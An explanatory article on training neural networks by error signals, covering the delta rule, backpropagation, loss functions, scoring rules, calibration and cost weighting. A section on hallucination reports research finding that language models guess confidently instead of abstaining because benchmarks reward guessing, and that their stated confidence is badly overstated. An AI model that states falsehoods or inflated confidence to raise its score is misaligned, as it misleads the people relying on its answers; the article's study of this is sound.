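# Designer-specified error feedback in neural network training

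## How an error signal trains a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and produces an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. A training procedure sets the weights. It starts them at more or less arbitrary values, runs the network on many examples, compares each output with the output that counts as correct, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. After enough adjustments, the network usually gets most of the examples right, and often gets new inputs right as well.

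The designer is the person or team that chooses the training rule, including the data and the measure of error. The target is the output that training treats as correct for a given input. A loss function turns the network's output and the target into one number, and training changes the weights to make that number small. The arithmetic that turns a mismatch into weight changes is the same for any target, including a false or arbitrary one.

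### Units, weights, training and use

*How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992) describes how the units that make up a network compute their outputs in two stages. A unit first multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on that connection and adds up the products to get its total input. It then converts the total input into an output using a fixed input-output function. A linear unit's output is proportional to its total input, a threshold unit's output has only two levels, and a sigmoid unit's output rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve. Units are usually arranged in layers. Input units hold the raw data, output units hold the answer, and "hidden" units lie between them.

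Hinton's example is a network that reads handwritten digits. It has 256 input units, each recording whether there is ink in one small patch of the image, and ten output units, one per digit. For an image of a 3, the target is high activity in the third output unit and low activity in the other nine. The error is the squared difference between the actual and target activities.

Training and use are usually separate phases. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes a machine that an operator trained by setting a pattern on a grid of toggle switches, setting another switch to show whether the desired output was +1 or −1, and adjusting the weights. After training, the machine classified the original patterns and distorted versions of them without further changes to the weights. In most systems today, the weights are also frozen after training, and a new input changes only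 the activities that pass through them. The network therefore doesn't learn from a mistake made in use unless someone collects it and trains the network again.

### The delta rule

The smallest network that can learn has one input x, one weight w and one linear unit, whose output is y = wx. Let the target be t and the loss be

L = ½(t − y)²

The ½ is there only to cancel a 2 that appears in the next step. To know how to change w, one needs the slope of the loss with respect to w, which is how much L changes when w changes slightly. The chain rule of calculus splits this slope into two factors. The loss changes with the output at the rate −(t − y), and the output changes with the weight at the rate x. Their product is

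dL/dw = −(t − y)x

With many weights there is one such slope for each, and the list of them is the gradient. Moving each weight against its slope lowers the loss, so the weight change is

Δw = η(t − y)x

where η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that the designer picks. This is the delta rule. The quantity t − y is the error signal, often written δ (delta). Its sign decides whether the output should rise or fall. The factor x scales the correction by how much the input contributed, so the weight on an input of zero does not move at all.

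A network with input x = 2 and weight w = 0.5 outputs 1. Suppose we train it with a learning rate of η = 0.1 in two separate runs, both starting from w = 0.5, with a target of 3 in the first and −1 in the second.

| | Target 3 | Target −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Error signal, t − y | 2 | −2 |
| Weight change | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| New weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New output | 1.8 | 0.2 |
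| Loss, before and after | 2, then 0.72 | 2, then 0.72 |

The two columns have the same network, input and rule, but the weight moves in opposite directions. Neither x = 2 nor w = 0.5 makes 3 a better target than −1. The loss falls by the same amount in both cases, so by that measure training succeeds equally. If the steps continue, each one shrinks the remaining gap to 60% of its size, and the weight approaches 1.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

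In this example, a learning rate of 0.25 would close the gap in a single step, while any rate above 0.5 would overshoot so far that the error grows with every repetition. With many examples, closing the gap at once is not ideal, because correcting the network for one example disturbs its answer to another. Widrow and Hoff noticed that after they corrected their machine for a second pattern, the error on the first was small but not necessarily zero. Through statistical analysis, they found that slower adaptation is more precise.

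Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, point out that for linear units without hidden layers, the total squared error, plotted over all possible weight settings, forms a bowl with a single minimum. With a small enough learning rate, the delta rule is guaranteed to find the weights at that minimum.

### Errors for units that have no target

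A network with no hidden units cannot learn some very simple tasks. The classic case is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. If either input alone is enough to switch the output on, both together push it further on, and no choice of weights avoids this. Adding one hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on and has a strong negative weight to the output solves the problem.

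The delta rule can't set the weights that lead into the hidden unit, because it needs a target and the designer has supplied one only for the output. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) describe hidden units as ones "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". Backpropagation, the procedure they present, gets an error signal for a hidden unit without assigning it a target. It calculates how much the loss would change if the hidden unit's output changed slightly, which depends only on the errors at later units and the weights that connect the hidden unit to them.

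A chain of two linear units can show how an error signal trains a network. The input x feeds a hidden unit with output h = w₁x, which feeds an output unit with output y = w₂h. Let x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2, the target t = 2 and the learning rate η = 0.1.

1. In the forward pass, h = 0.5 and y = 1.
2. The output unit's error signal is t − y = 1.
3. The weight w₂ changes by the delta rule, with h as its input: 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. It rises to 2.05.
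4. The hidden unit's error signal is the output unit's error signal times the connecting weight, using the value of w₂ from before the update: 1 × 2 = 2.
5. The weight w₁ changes by the same rule, with x as its input: 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. It rises to 0.7.

The new output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, closer to the target of 2 than the old output of 1. Step 4 can be checked by changing h slightly and recomputing the loss. Raising h from 0.5 to 0.51 with w₂ fixed raises the output from 1 to 1.02 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4802. The loss falls by about 0.02 when h rises by 0.01, so the slope is about −2, which is the error signal with its sign reversed.

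The calculation contains no correct value for the hidden unit's output, so the 2 in step 4 does not measure a distance from one. Had the designer set t = 0, the output's error signal would have been −1, the hidden unit's −2, and w₁ would have fallen by 0.2. The designer's choice of target thus determines the direction in which every weight in the chain moves.

In larger networks, a hidden unit feeds many others. Its error signal is the sum of those units' error signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight. If the unit is nonlinear, this sum is also multiplied by the slope of the unit's own input-output function. The calculation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Its great advantage is efficiency. Hinton notes that one could also perturb each weight to find how the error changes, but that takes a separate trial for every weight. According to Rumelhart and colleagues,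 the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass, however many weights there are.

The two linear units in the chain are equivalent to one linear unit with weight w₁w₂, so hidden units help only if they are nonlinear. They must also be smooth, because a threshold unit has a slope of zero everywhere except at its threshold, where the slope is infinite, and no useful error can pass back through it. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, a sigmoid that runs between 0 and 1. They also found that the weights must not all start equal, because hidden units with identical connections receive identical error signals and so stay identical. Starting with small random weights prevents this.

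With hidden units, the error surface is no longer bowl-shaped, and training can settle in a local minimum, a point where every small step increases the error even though the error is lower elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues encountered this only twice in hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, but they had no general proof that it would stay rare.

In an experiment from the 1986 paper, a network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to activate the output unit for the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input coding held no information about who was related to whom. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, some of the hidden units had come to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family, although only the output units had been given targets.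 The network also answered the four remaining facts correctly, though four is a very small test.

### From the perceptron to backpropagation

The idea of correcting a network by its errors is older than the method for training hidden units. Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) proposed a theory of a hypothetical nervous system called the perceptron, and his book *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) set out exact definitions. Rosenblatt (1962) defines a "reinforcement control system" as a mechanism outside the perceptron that changes its connections according to fixed rules. "Reinforcement" here covers any rule for changing weights, which is broader than its later association with reward. In hardware experiments, this mechanism was usually a human operator. His error-correction procedure changes the weights only when the response is wrong, and the sign of the error determines the sign of the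 change.

Widrow and Hoff's machine, Adaline, had sixteen input switches and seventeen weights, one of them a threshold. For each pattern, the operator read the error on a meter and changed every weight by the same amount, so that each change removed one seventeenth of the error. This is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1/17, because every input is +1 or −1 and the seventeen squared inputs add up to 17. Adaline's error was the difference between the desired output and the weighted sum before it was rounded to a category. The operator could therefore still correct the weights for a pattern on the correct side of the threshold if its reading was too weak, whereas Rosenblatt's procedure would have left them unchanged.

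Neither the simple perceptron nor a single Adaline had hidden units that learned. In the simple perceptron, the connections from the sensory units to the next layer were fixed, and error correction changed only the last set of weights. Hinton credits Paul Werbos with inventing backpropagation around 1974, while a doctoral student at Harvard. The method went largely unnoticed until David Rumelhart and David Parker independently rediscovered it in the early 1980s, and the 1986 paper made it popular. In *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022) describe psychology's Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning as basically a version of the delta rule with some added assumptions.

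### What the designer fixes

Hoppe and colleagues stress that an architecture and a learning rule do not fully specify a model, because much depends on how the inputs and outputs represent the problem. In all, the designer makes eight choices before or during training.

- Input coding, or which features of the world reach the network and as what numbers. Exclusive-or becomes learnable without any hidden unit if the designer adds a third input that is on whenever the first two are both on.
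- Output coding. Widrow and Hoff trained Adaline to sort the letters T, G and F by assigning them +60, 0 and −60 on the meter dial. That puts G halfway between T and F, which nothing about the letters does. Hinton's ten separate digit units impose no such order.
- Examples, meaning which inputs appear in training and how often. Adaline could train on clean patterns repeated many times or on a single pass through noisy ones.
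- Targets. Even where the right answer is obvious, its numerical form is a decision. Rumelhart and colleagues typically used 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0 and 1, since a logistic unit reaches 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights.
- The loss. All the training described above with a loss function uses squared error, and other losses weigh the same mismatch differently. In the family-tree experiment there was also a tolerance: the error counted as zero once units that should be on exceeded 0.8 and units that should be off fell below 0.2.
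- Architecture, which covers the number of units and layers, the permitted connections and the input-output functions. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, found that exclusive-or took about 245 presentations with two hidden units and about 120 with thirty-two.
- The learning rule, including the learning rate, the starting weights and any additions to plain gradient descent. Rumelhart and colleagues often added momentum, which carries part of the previous weight change into the next. In the family-tree network they also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, to make the result easier to interpret.
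- The stopping point. Hinton's digit network trains until it classifies every image correctly, and Chauvin stopped at an error of 0.01 per pattern. Widrow and Hoff took small errors, fluctuating about a stable average, as the sign that Adaline had converged. Whatever error remains when the designer stops goes into use with the frozen weights.

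## What a loss function asks a network to estimate

In the examples so far, each input had one correct target. In real data, the same input often comes with different targets. Two houses of the same size on the same street can sell for different prices, and the same symptoms can come from different illnesses. A network gives only one output for each input, so it can't match all of these targets. The loss function determines which output is the best compromise.

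The expected loss of a prediction is its average loss over all possible outcomes for a given input, weighted by their probabilities. A loss function's ideal answer for an input is the prediction with the lowest expected loss. Training lowers the average loss over the examples, so with enough data it pushes a flexible enough network towards the ideal answer for every input.

### Mean, median and quantile

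Suppose the outcomes that follow some input are 0, 0 and 10, equally often. Write Y for the outcome, a for the prediction and E for an average over outcomes. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)²] = E[Y²] − 2aE[Y] + a²

The slope of the expected squared error with respect to the answer a is 2a − 2E[Y], which is zero only when a equals E[Y]. The answer that minimizes expected squared error is therefore the mean, here 3.33, even though Y never takes that value. At 3.33, the delta rule's error signals for the three outcomes are −3.33, −3.33 and +6.67, which cancel.

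Absolute error, |Y − a|, is smallest on average when the prediction a is the median of the outcome Y. Raising a slightly increases the loss for every outcome at or below a and decreases it by the same amount for every outcome above a. If F(a) is the probability that the outcome is at or below a, the slope of the expected loss is F(a) − (1 − F(a)), or 2F(a) − 1, which changes sign where F(a) reaches one half, at the median. The median of 0, 0 and 10 is 0, and it would still be 0 if the 10 were 1,000, but the mean would rise to about 333.

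The quantile loss, or pinball loss, penalizes errors in one direction more than errors in the other. The designer picks a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1. Each unit by which the outcome exceeds the prediction adds τ to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 1 − τ. The slope of the expected loss at a prediction a is (1 − τ)F(a) − τ(1 − F(a)), which simplifies to F(a) − τ. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the τ-quantile, the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability τ. For τ = 0.9 in the example, the slope is 0.67 − 0.9 = −0.23 everywhere between 0 and 10, so raising the prediction lowers the expected loss until the prediction reaches 10.

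| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected pinball loss, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.33 | **3.33** | 3.00 |
| 3.33 | **22.22** | 4.44 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 66.67 | 6.67 | **0.67** |

Three networks trained on the same data with these losses would give three different answers, each correct under its own loss. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) therefore holds that whoever requests a forecast must either specify the loss in advance or name the quantity wanted and use a loss that fits it. The second option is not always available, because some quantities are not the best answer under any loss function. One example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure that averages the financial losses in the worst cases.

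### Probabilities and proper scoring rules

When the outcome is a category, the network usually outputs a probability for each one. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the category that occurred. For an event with true probability p and a network output q, the expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. In the example above, the network should therefore output one third as the probability of a 10. With more than two categories, the expected cross-entropy is the entropy of the true probabilities, which no prediction can change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities all match the true ones and positive otherwise. The expected cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the network outputs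 the true probability of every category, given the input. For a language model, which learns by predicting the next word of a text, these are the probabilities that each word comes next.

A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score (*Proper local scoring rules*, 2011). It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Cross-entropy, or the log score, is strictly proper. Squared error applied to the mean of a forecast is proper but not strictly proper, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). In the running example, a forecast that the outcome is certain to be 3.33 gets the same score as the true forecast because both have the same mean.

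The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. It is also strictly proper, because the slope of its expected value is 2(q − p), where q is the forecast and p the true probability, so the expected score is lowest only when q = p. The two rules have the same optimal forecast but penalize confident mistakes very differently.

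| Probability given to an event that then occurred | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 |

The Brier score is at most 1, but the log score has no upper limit. Suppose an event occurs once in 100 cases and a network gives it a probability of one in 10,000. Its expected log score is about 65% worse than that of a network that outputs the true 1%, but its expected Brier score is only 1% worse. If a network can't get everything right, fixing rare, confident mistakes therefore improves its log score much more than its Brier score.

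### The noise each loss assumes

*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) derives the common losses from maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed data most probable. The designer assumes that each outcome is the network's prediction plus random noise from a chosen distribution, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data. If the noise is Gaussian with fixed standard deviation σ, the loss for an outcome y and prediction f is (y − f)²/2σ² plus a constant, so minimising it is the same as minimising squared error. Laplace noise, which makes large deviations more common, leads to absolute error, |y − f|, in the same way. The same steps give cross-entropy for yes-or-no outcomes and for outcomes with several categories.

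The mean minimizes expected squared error whatever the shape of the noise. The assumption that the noise is Gaussian matters when someone uses the mean to describe the outcomes, or has little data to estimate it from. A Gaussian fitted to 0, 0 and 10 peaks at 3.33 and gives negative values a probability of about 24%, although the outcome is never negative. Squared error is also sensitive to outliers, because a Gaussian makes them nearly impossible and the fit has to move a long way to accommodate one.

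Berzal also shows that a sigmoid unit with cross-entropy has the same error signal as the delta rule, target minus output. With squared error, this signal is also multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1, even if the output is wrong. If the target is 1 and the output is 0.01, the signal is 0.99 with cross-entropy and about 0.01 with squared error.

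### What keeps real networks from the ideal answer

Even the ideal answer usually has a loss above zero. In the running example, no prediction can bring the expected squared error below 22.22, so a loss that stops falling does not prove that a network has failed. Real networks also fall short of the ideal answer, usually because they have too little data, they can't represent the answer, or their training stops too early or gets stuck.

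If an input appears only once in the data, with an outcome of 10, then predicting 10 gives the lowest loss under all three losses in the first table. The network can improve on that prediction only by combining the case with similar ones, which works for house prices but not for facts that follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so no network, whatever its size, can work out one that is missing from the data.

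They also give the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Since it receives only "out of" in both cases, it must be wrong at least half the time. Given those two words, the correct probability is one half for each completion, so the error comes from the input, not the loss. Modern language models have a milder version of this limitation because they receive text in chunks of several letters. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model that first writes out its reasoning spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

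Optimisation can also fall short, for instance when training settles in a local minimum. The designer can deliberately change the ideal answer, for instance by giving some classes more weight in the loss. The loss constrains the network only a little on inputs unlike any in the data, so two networks with equal losses can disagree on those inputs.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Minimising cross-entropy tends to make a network calibrated. If a network outputs 0.9 for a group of cases in which the event occurs 70% of the time, its average loss on them is 0.76, and lowering all of those outputs to 0.7 would reduce it to 0.61. This improvement requires no further information about individual cases.

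Calibration is therefore much easier to reach than accuracy, and it does not imply accuracy. In the running example, a network that gave a 10 a probability of one third every time would be perfectly calibrated. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, gives the more extreme example of a model that has no calibration error because it always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence.

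The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Language models seem to be well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues reprint a multiple-choice test in which the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated. They contrast this with models after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant and often replace cross-entropy with reinforcement learning.

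Recent measurements of finished models show much worse calibration. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models for answers and confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from dozens of fields. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.47 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to 0.85 for Google's small Gemma-3n. Google's Gemini-3-Flash had an average confidence of 89% and a calibration error of 0.50. Brier scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. A model that reported 50% for every question would have scored 0.25, better than all ten.

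These figures don't refute the derivation for cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues measured the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, whereas cross-entropy trains the probabilities the model gives to the next word. Nothing in pretraining requires the two to agree. The test's makers also chose questions because they were difficult for models, which makes overconfidence likely to show. The authors caution that a stated confidence may not capture a model's real uncertainty.

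### When guessing beats "I don't know"

The same arithmetic gives the best answer under a test's scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A test-taker who is right with probability c expects c points from answering and none from abstaining, so answering is better whenever c is above zero. Even a wild guess at a birthday, with about one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

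Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. Someone who has confidence c in an answer then expects to score c − (1 − c)L by giving it, which is positive only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the grader sets L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) With a penalty of 3, someone who is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 from answering and should abstain, while someone 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer.

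Kalai and colleagues use this to explain hallucination, a language model's habit of stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. The first part of their explanation concerns pretraining on a corpus that contains no false statements. A model that matched the true distribution of such text would never err, but they show that a calibrated model trained on finite data sometimes must. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test the classifier on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus a term for miscalibration and another that is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, a person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and no pattern separates them,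 so the classifier fails and the model must err too.

The proof also gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a version without prompts or abstentions in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Other causes add to the error rate. For example, models often invent titles of published papers, even though real titles usually appear many times in the training data. The 2026 paper attributes this to poor representation.

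Pretraining can't be the whole story, because post-training could teach a model to abstain. A model that answered only from a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would no longer be calibrated as a model of text. The second part of the argument is about why the habit survives:

1. Under grading that gives abstention no credit, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining.
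2. Most of the influential benchmarks grade this way.
3. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their benchmark scores.
4. A change that replaces wrong guesses with "I don't know" tends to lower those scores, so developers have a reason to reject it.

The first premise is a short proof. For the second, the paper reviews ten prominent benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. The third is plausible, since companies publish these scores when they release models, but it's the least documented. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The paper doesn't include the decisive experiment, which would train the same model under both kinds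 of grading and compare the results. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how the field grades models, though the proofs and the benchmark count are easy to check.

OpenAI's reported results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that accuracy can favour the less reliable model. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

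For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to cut errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, and the system abstained if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. They then added the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. With the rule stated, the method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. The gain at zero penalty didn't come from abstaining, because in that condition the system always gave the better of two answers. The method would also have improved all four models' scores under an unstated penalty of 1. The main reason to state the rule is thus that there is no agreed penalty. A mistake about an elevator's capacity matters more than one about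 an acronym, and a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated.

The paper acknowledges that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, which is an obvious objection to open rubrics. A model could learn to abstain when a question states a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers, partly correct ones and long texts that contain several claims.

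In the 2026 experiments, models that were told the penalty for a wrong answer abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. Wang and colleagues found even less adjustment when they varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 on three benchmarks. Their models went on answering almost everything, although at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Telling the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

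They also applied the optimal threshold to each stated confidence instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to −0.004 after scaling for the penalty. The models had used their confidence poorly, but it was also too high, so even with the optimal threshold all ten scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining.

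*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its prompts stated the threshold, telling the model to answer a multiple-choice question only if it was more than a given percentage confident and otherwise to ask for help. At a threshold of 100%, where a model should almost always ask, 13 of 20 wordings produced abstention rates above 80% in one model. The prompts in Wang's experiments gave a penalty from which the model had to work out the threshold, which may explain part of the disagreement, though the models and questions also differed. *I-CALM* (2026) proposes a third variant, which combines stated payoffs with instructions to be humble and truthful, without changing the model. If wording makes this much difference, results from a single prompt are weak evidence about whether a model can abstain when it should.

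## How designers choose a loss function

Every loss function has its own ideal answer, so a designer can start with the answer a decision requires and look for a loss that leads to it. This involves settling six questions in order.

1. What decision will the output serve?
2. What does each kind of mistake cost?
3. What form should the output take: a category, a number or a probability?
4. Which loss has that output as its ideal answer and also gives a usable gradient?
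5. Which extra terms should the loss include, and with what weights?
6. How will the designer check the trained network against the decision and its costs?

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, take most of these steps for a small commercial model from the company FLock.io. A program lists several options, for example that a command is safe or unsafe to run, and the model gives a probability for each. The program compares these probabilities with a threshold so that it can send uncertain cases elsewhere. The designers therefore chose a proper scoring rule, a weighted average of cross-entropy and the Brier score. They value the Brier score for its bounded penalty.

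### Why training can't count mistakes

When the output serves a yes-or-no decision and all mistakes are equally bad, the designer wants as few mistakes as possible. The number of mistakes can't serve as the loss, though, because its gradient, like a threshold unit's, is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a unit with one weight w answers yes when wx is above 1, and yes is correct for the input x = 2. At w = 0.3 the unit computes 0.6 and makes one mistake. At w = 0.31 it computes 0.62 and still makes one mistake, so the slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't change the weight. The count changes only as w passes 0.5, where it drops from one to zero. Searching without a gradient isn't practical either, because minimising the count is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves large cases exactly in a reasonable time.

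Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth loss that stands in for a quantity with no usable gradient. Let y be +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and let the network output a score f, where a positive score means yes. The margin m = yf is positive when the network is right. Three common surrogates are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), the squared loss, (1 − m)², and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which equals cross-entropy applied to a sigmoid of the score. (The hinge loss has a kink at m = 1, but its slope is usable everywhere else.)

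Minimising a surrogate loss doesn't automatically minimise mistakes. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved that for convex surrogates, whose graphs never bend downwards, it does so exactly when the loss has a well-defined, negative slope at a margin of zero.

This is enough to put the minimum of the expected loss on the side of the likelier answer. If φ (phi) is the surrogate and p is the probability that the answer is yes, the expected loss of a score f is pφ(f) + (1 − p)φ(−f), and its slope at f = 0 is (2p − 1)φ′(0). Because φ′(0) is negative, the slope is negative when yes is likelier, so raising the score above zero lowers the expected loss. The expected loss is convex, so its minimum must then lie at a positive score, which is the decision with fewer mistakes. If no is likelier, the minimum lies at a negative score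 for the same reason.

The loss max(0, −m), which penalises only wrong answers, fails the test because it has a kink at zero. A score of 0 gives an expected loss of 0, the minimum, whatever p is, so the ideal score does not indicate which decision to make. The three common surrogates all pass, but their ideal scores carry different information.

| Surrogate | Ideal score when p = 0.6 | Ideal score when p = 0.9 |
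|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 |

The squared and logistic scores can be converted back into the probability p, but the hinge score can't. The hinge loss is therefore enough when both kinds of error are equally bad, but unsuitable when the decision threshold may change.

The theorem assumes a network flexible enough to give every input its own best score. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0, 1 and 10, the correct answers are no, no, yes and yes (coded as −1 and 1), and the network's output can only be a straight-line function of the input. Any rising line that crosses zero between 0 and 1 classifies all four correctly. The line with the smallest squared error is about 0.155x − 0.428, which misclassifies the input 1 by giving it a score of −0.27. Squared loss penalises a score well above 1 for the input 10, even though that score is on the correct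 side of zero, and this flattens the line.

### Costs as a threshold or as weights

Suppose a clinic screens for an illness, and a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If a patient has the illness with probability p, the expected harm is 9p if the clinic doesn't flag them and 1 − p if it does. Flagging therefore does less expected harm when p is above 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the general threshold as the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms.

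*StateComp* (2026) applies the same rule to deciding when to compress an AI agent's record of its past steps, and derives how much expected loss a wrong decision adds. The added loss is the sum of the losses for the two kinds of error, times the distance between p and the threshold. Failing to flag a patient with p = 0.3 therefore adds as much expected loss as 10 × 0.2 = 2 false alarms. For a patient at 0.11 the difference is only 0.1, so small errors in p do little harm near the threshold.

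The alternative is to put the costs into training by multiplying the loss on every true case by nine. The expected loss of an output q is then

−9p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Its slope is zero when q = 9p / (9p + 1 − p).

| True probability p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal output, unweighted | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ideal output, weighted 9 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

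A patient at the clinic's threshold of 0.1 now gets an output of 0.5. Flagging everyone above 0.5 gives the same decisions as before, but the output is no longer a probability, so a doctor who reads 0.79 as a 79% risk greatly overestimates the risk. Anyone who knows the weights can convert the output back to a probability. If the clinic trains with the weights and also keeps its threshold at 0.1, it applies the costs twice and flags everyone whose true probability is above about 1.2%, as if a missed case were as costly as 81 false alarms.

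### Whether costs belong in training

Putting costs into training and applying them to the decision give exactly the same result only if the network reaches its ideal answer. Charles Elkan, whose 2001 paper set out much of the theory, conjectured that the choice between them would make little difference. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Misaligned by Design* that putting costs into training can do harm.

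The experimenters trained networks on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard set of small labelled images, with one class weighted 99 to 1. They trained other networks on unweighted cross-entropy, then converted the outputs with the formula for the ideal weighted output. They scored both groups on the weighted loss, with five runs each. This test should favour weighted training, which trains on the same quantity that the test measures. For pneumonia, weighted training averaged a loss of 0.805 and conversion averaged 0.749, about 7% lower. The gap was 27% for pictures of cats and 1.4% for infiltration, a shadow on the lung. Conversion had the lower average loss in all seven comparisons, and in six of them its worst run beat the best run of weighted training.

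They argue that heavy weights flatten the loss. With a 99-to-1 weighting, the ideal output is 0.92 for a patient with a true probability of 0.1 and 0.99 for a patient at 0.5. A network that learns to tell these patients apart barely changes its outputs, so its loss barely falls and the gradient toward learning the difference is small. They concede that the effect reverses at extreme probabilities, so weighting might help on tasks that are easy to learn.

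The result has limits because a ratio of 99 to 1 is extreme and the experimenters picked the best point in each training run by its score on the test data, which inflates both methods' scores. The gap was smaller on actual classification decisions. Conversion did better for pneumonia (0.309 against 0.292, where higher is better), but the two methods tied for infiltration and for an enlarged heart. Unweighted outputs without conversion did much worse than weighted training, so the finding doesn't justify ignoring costs.

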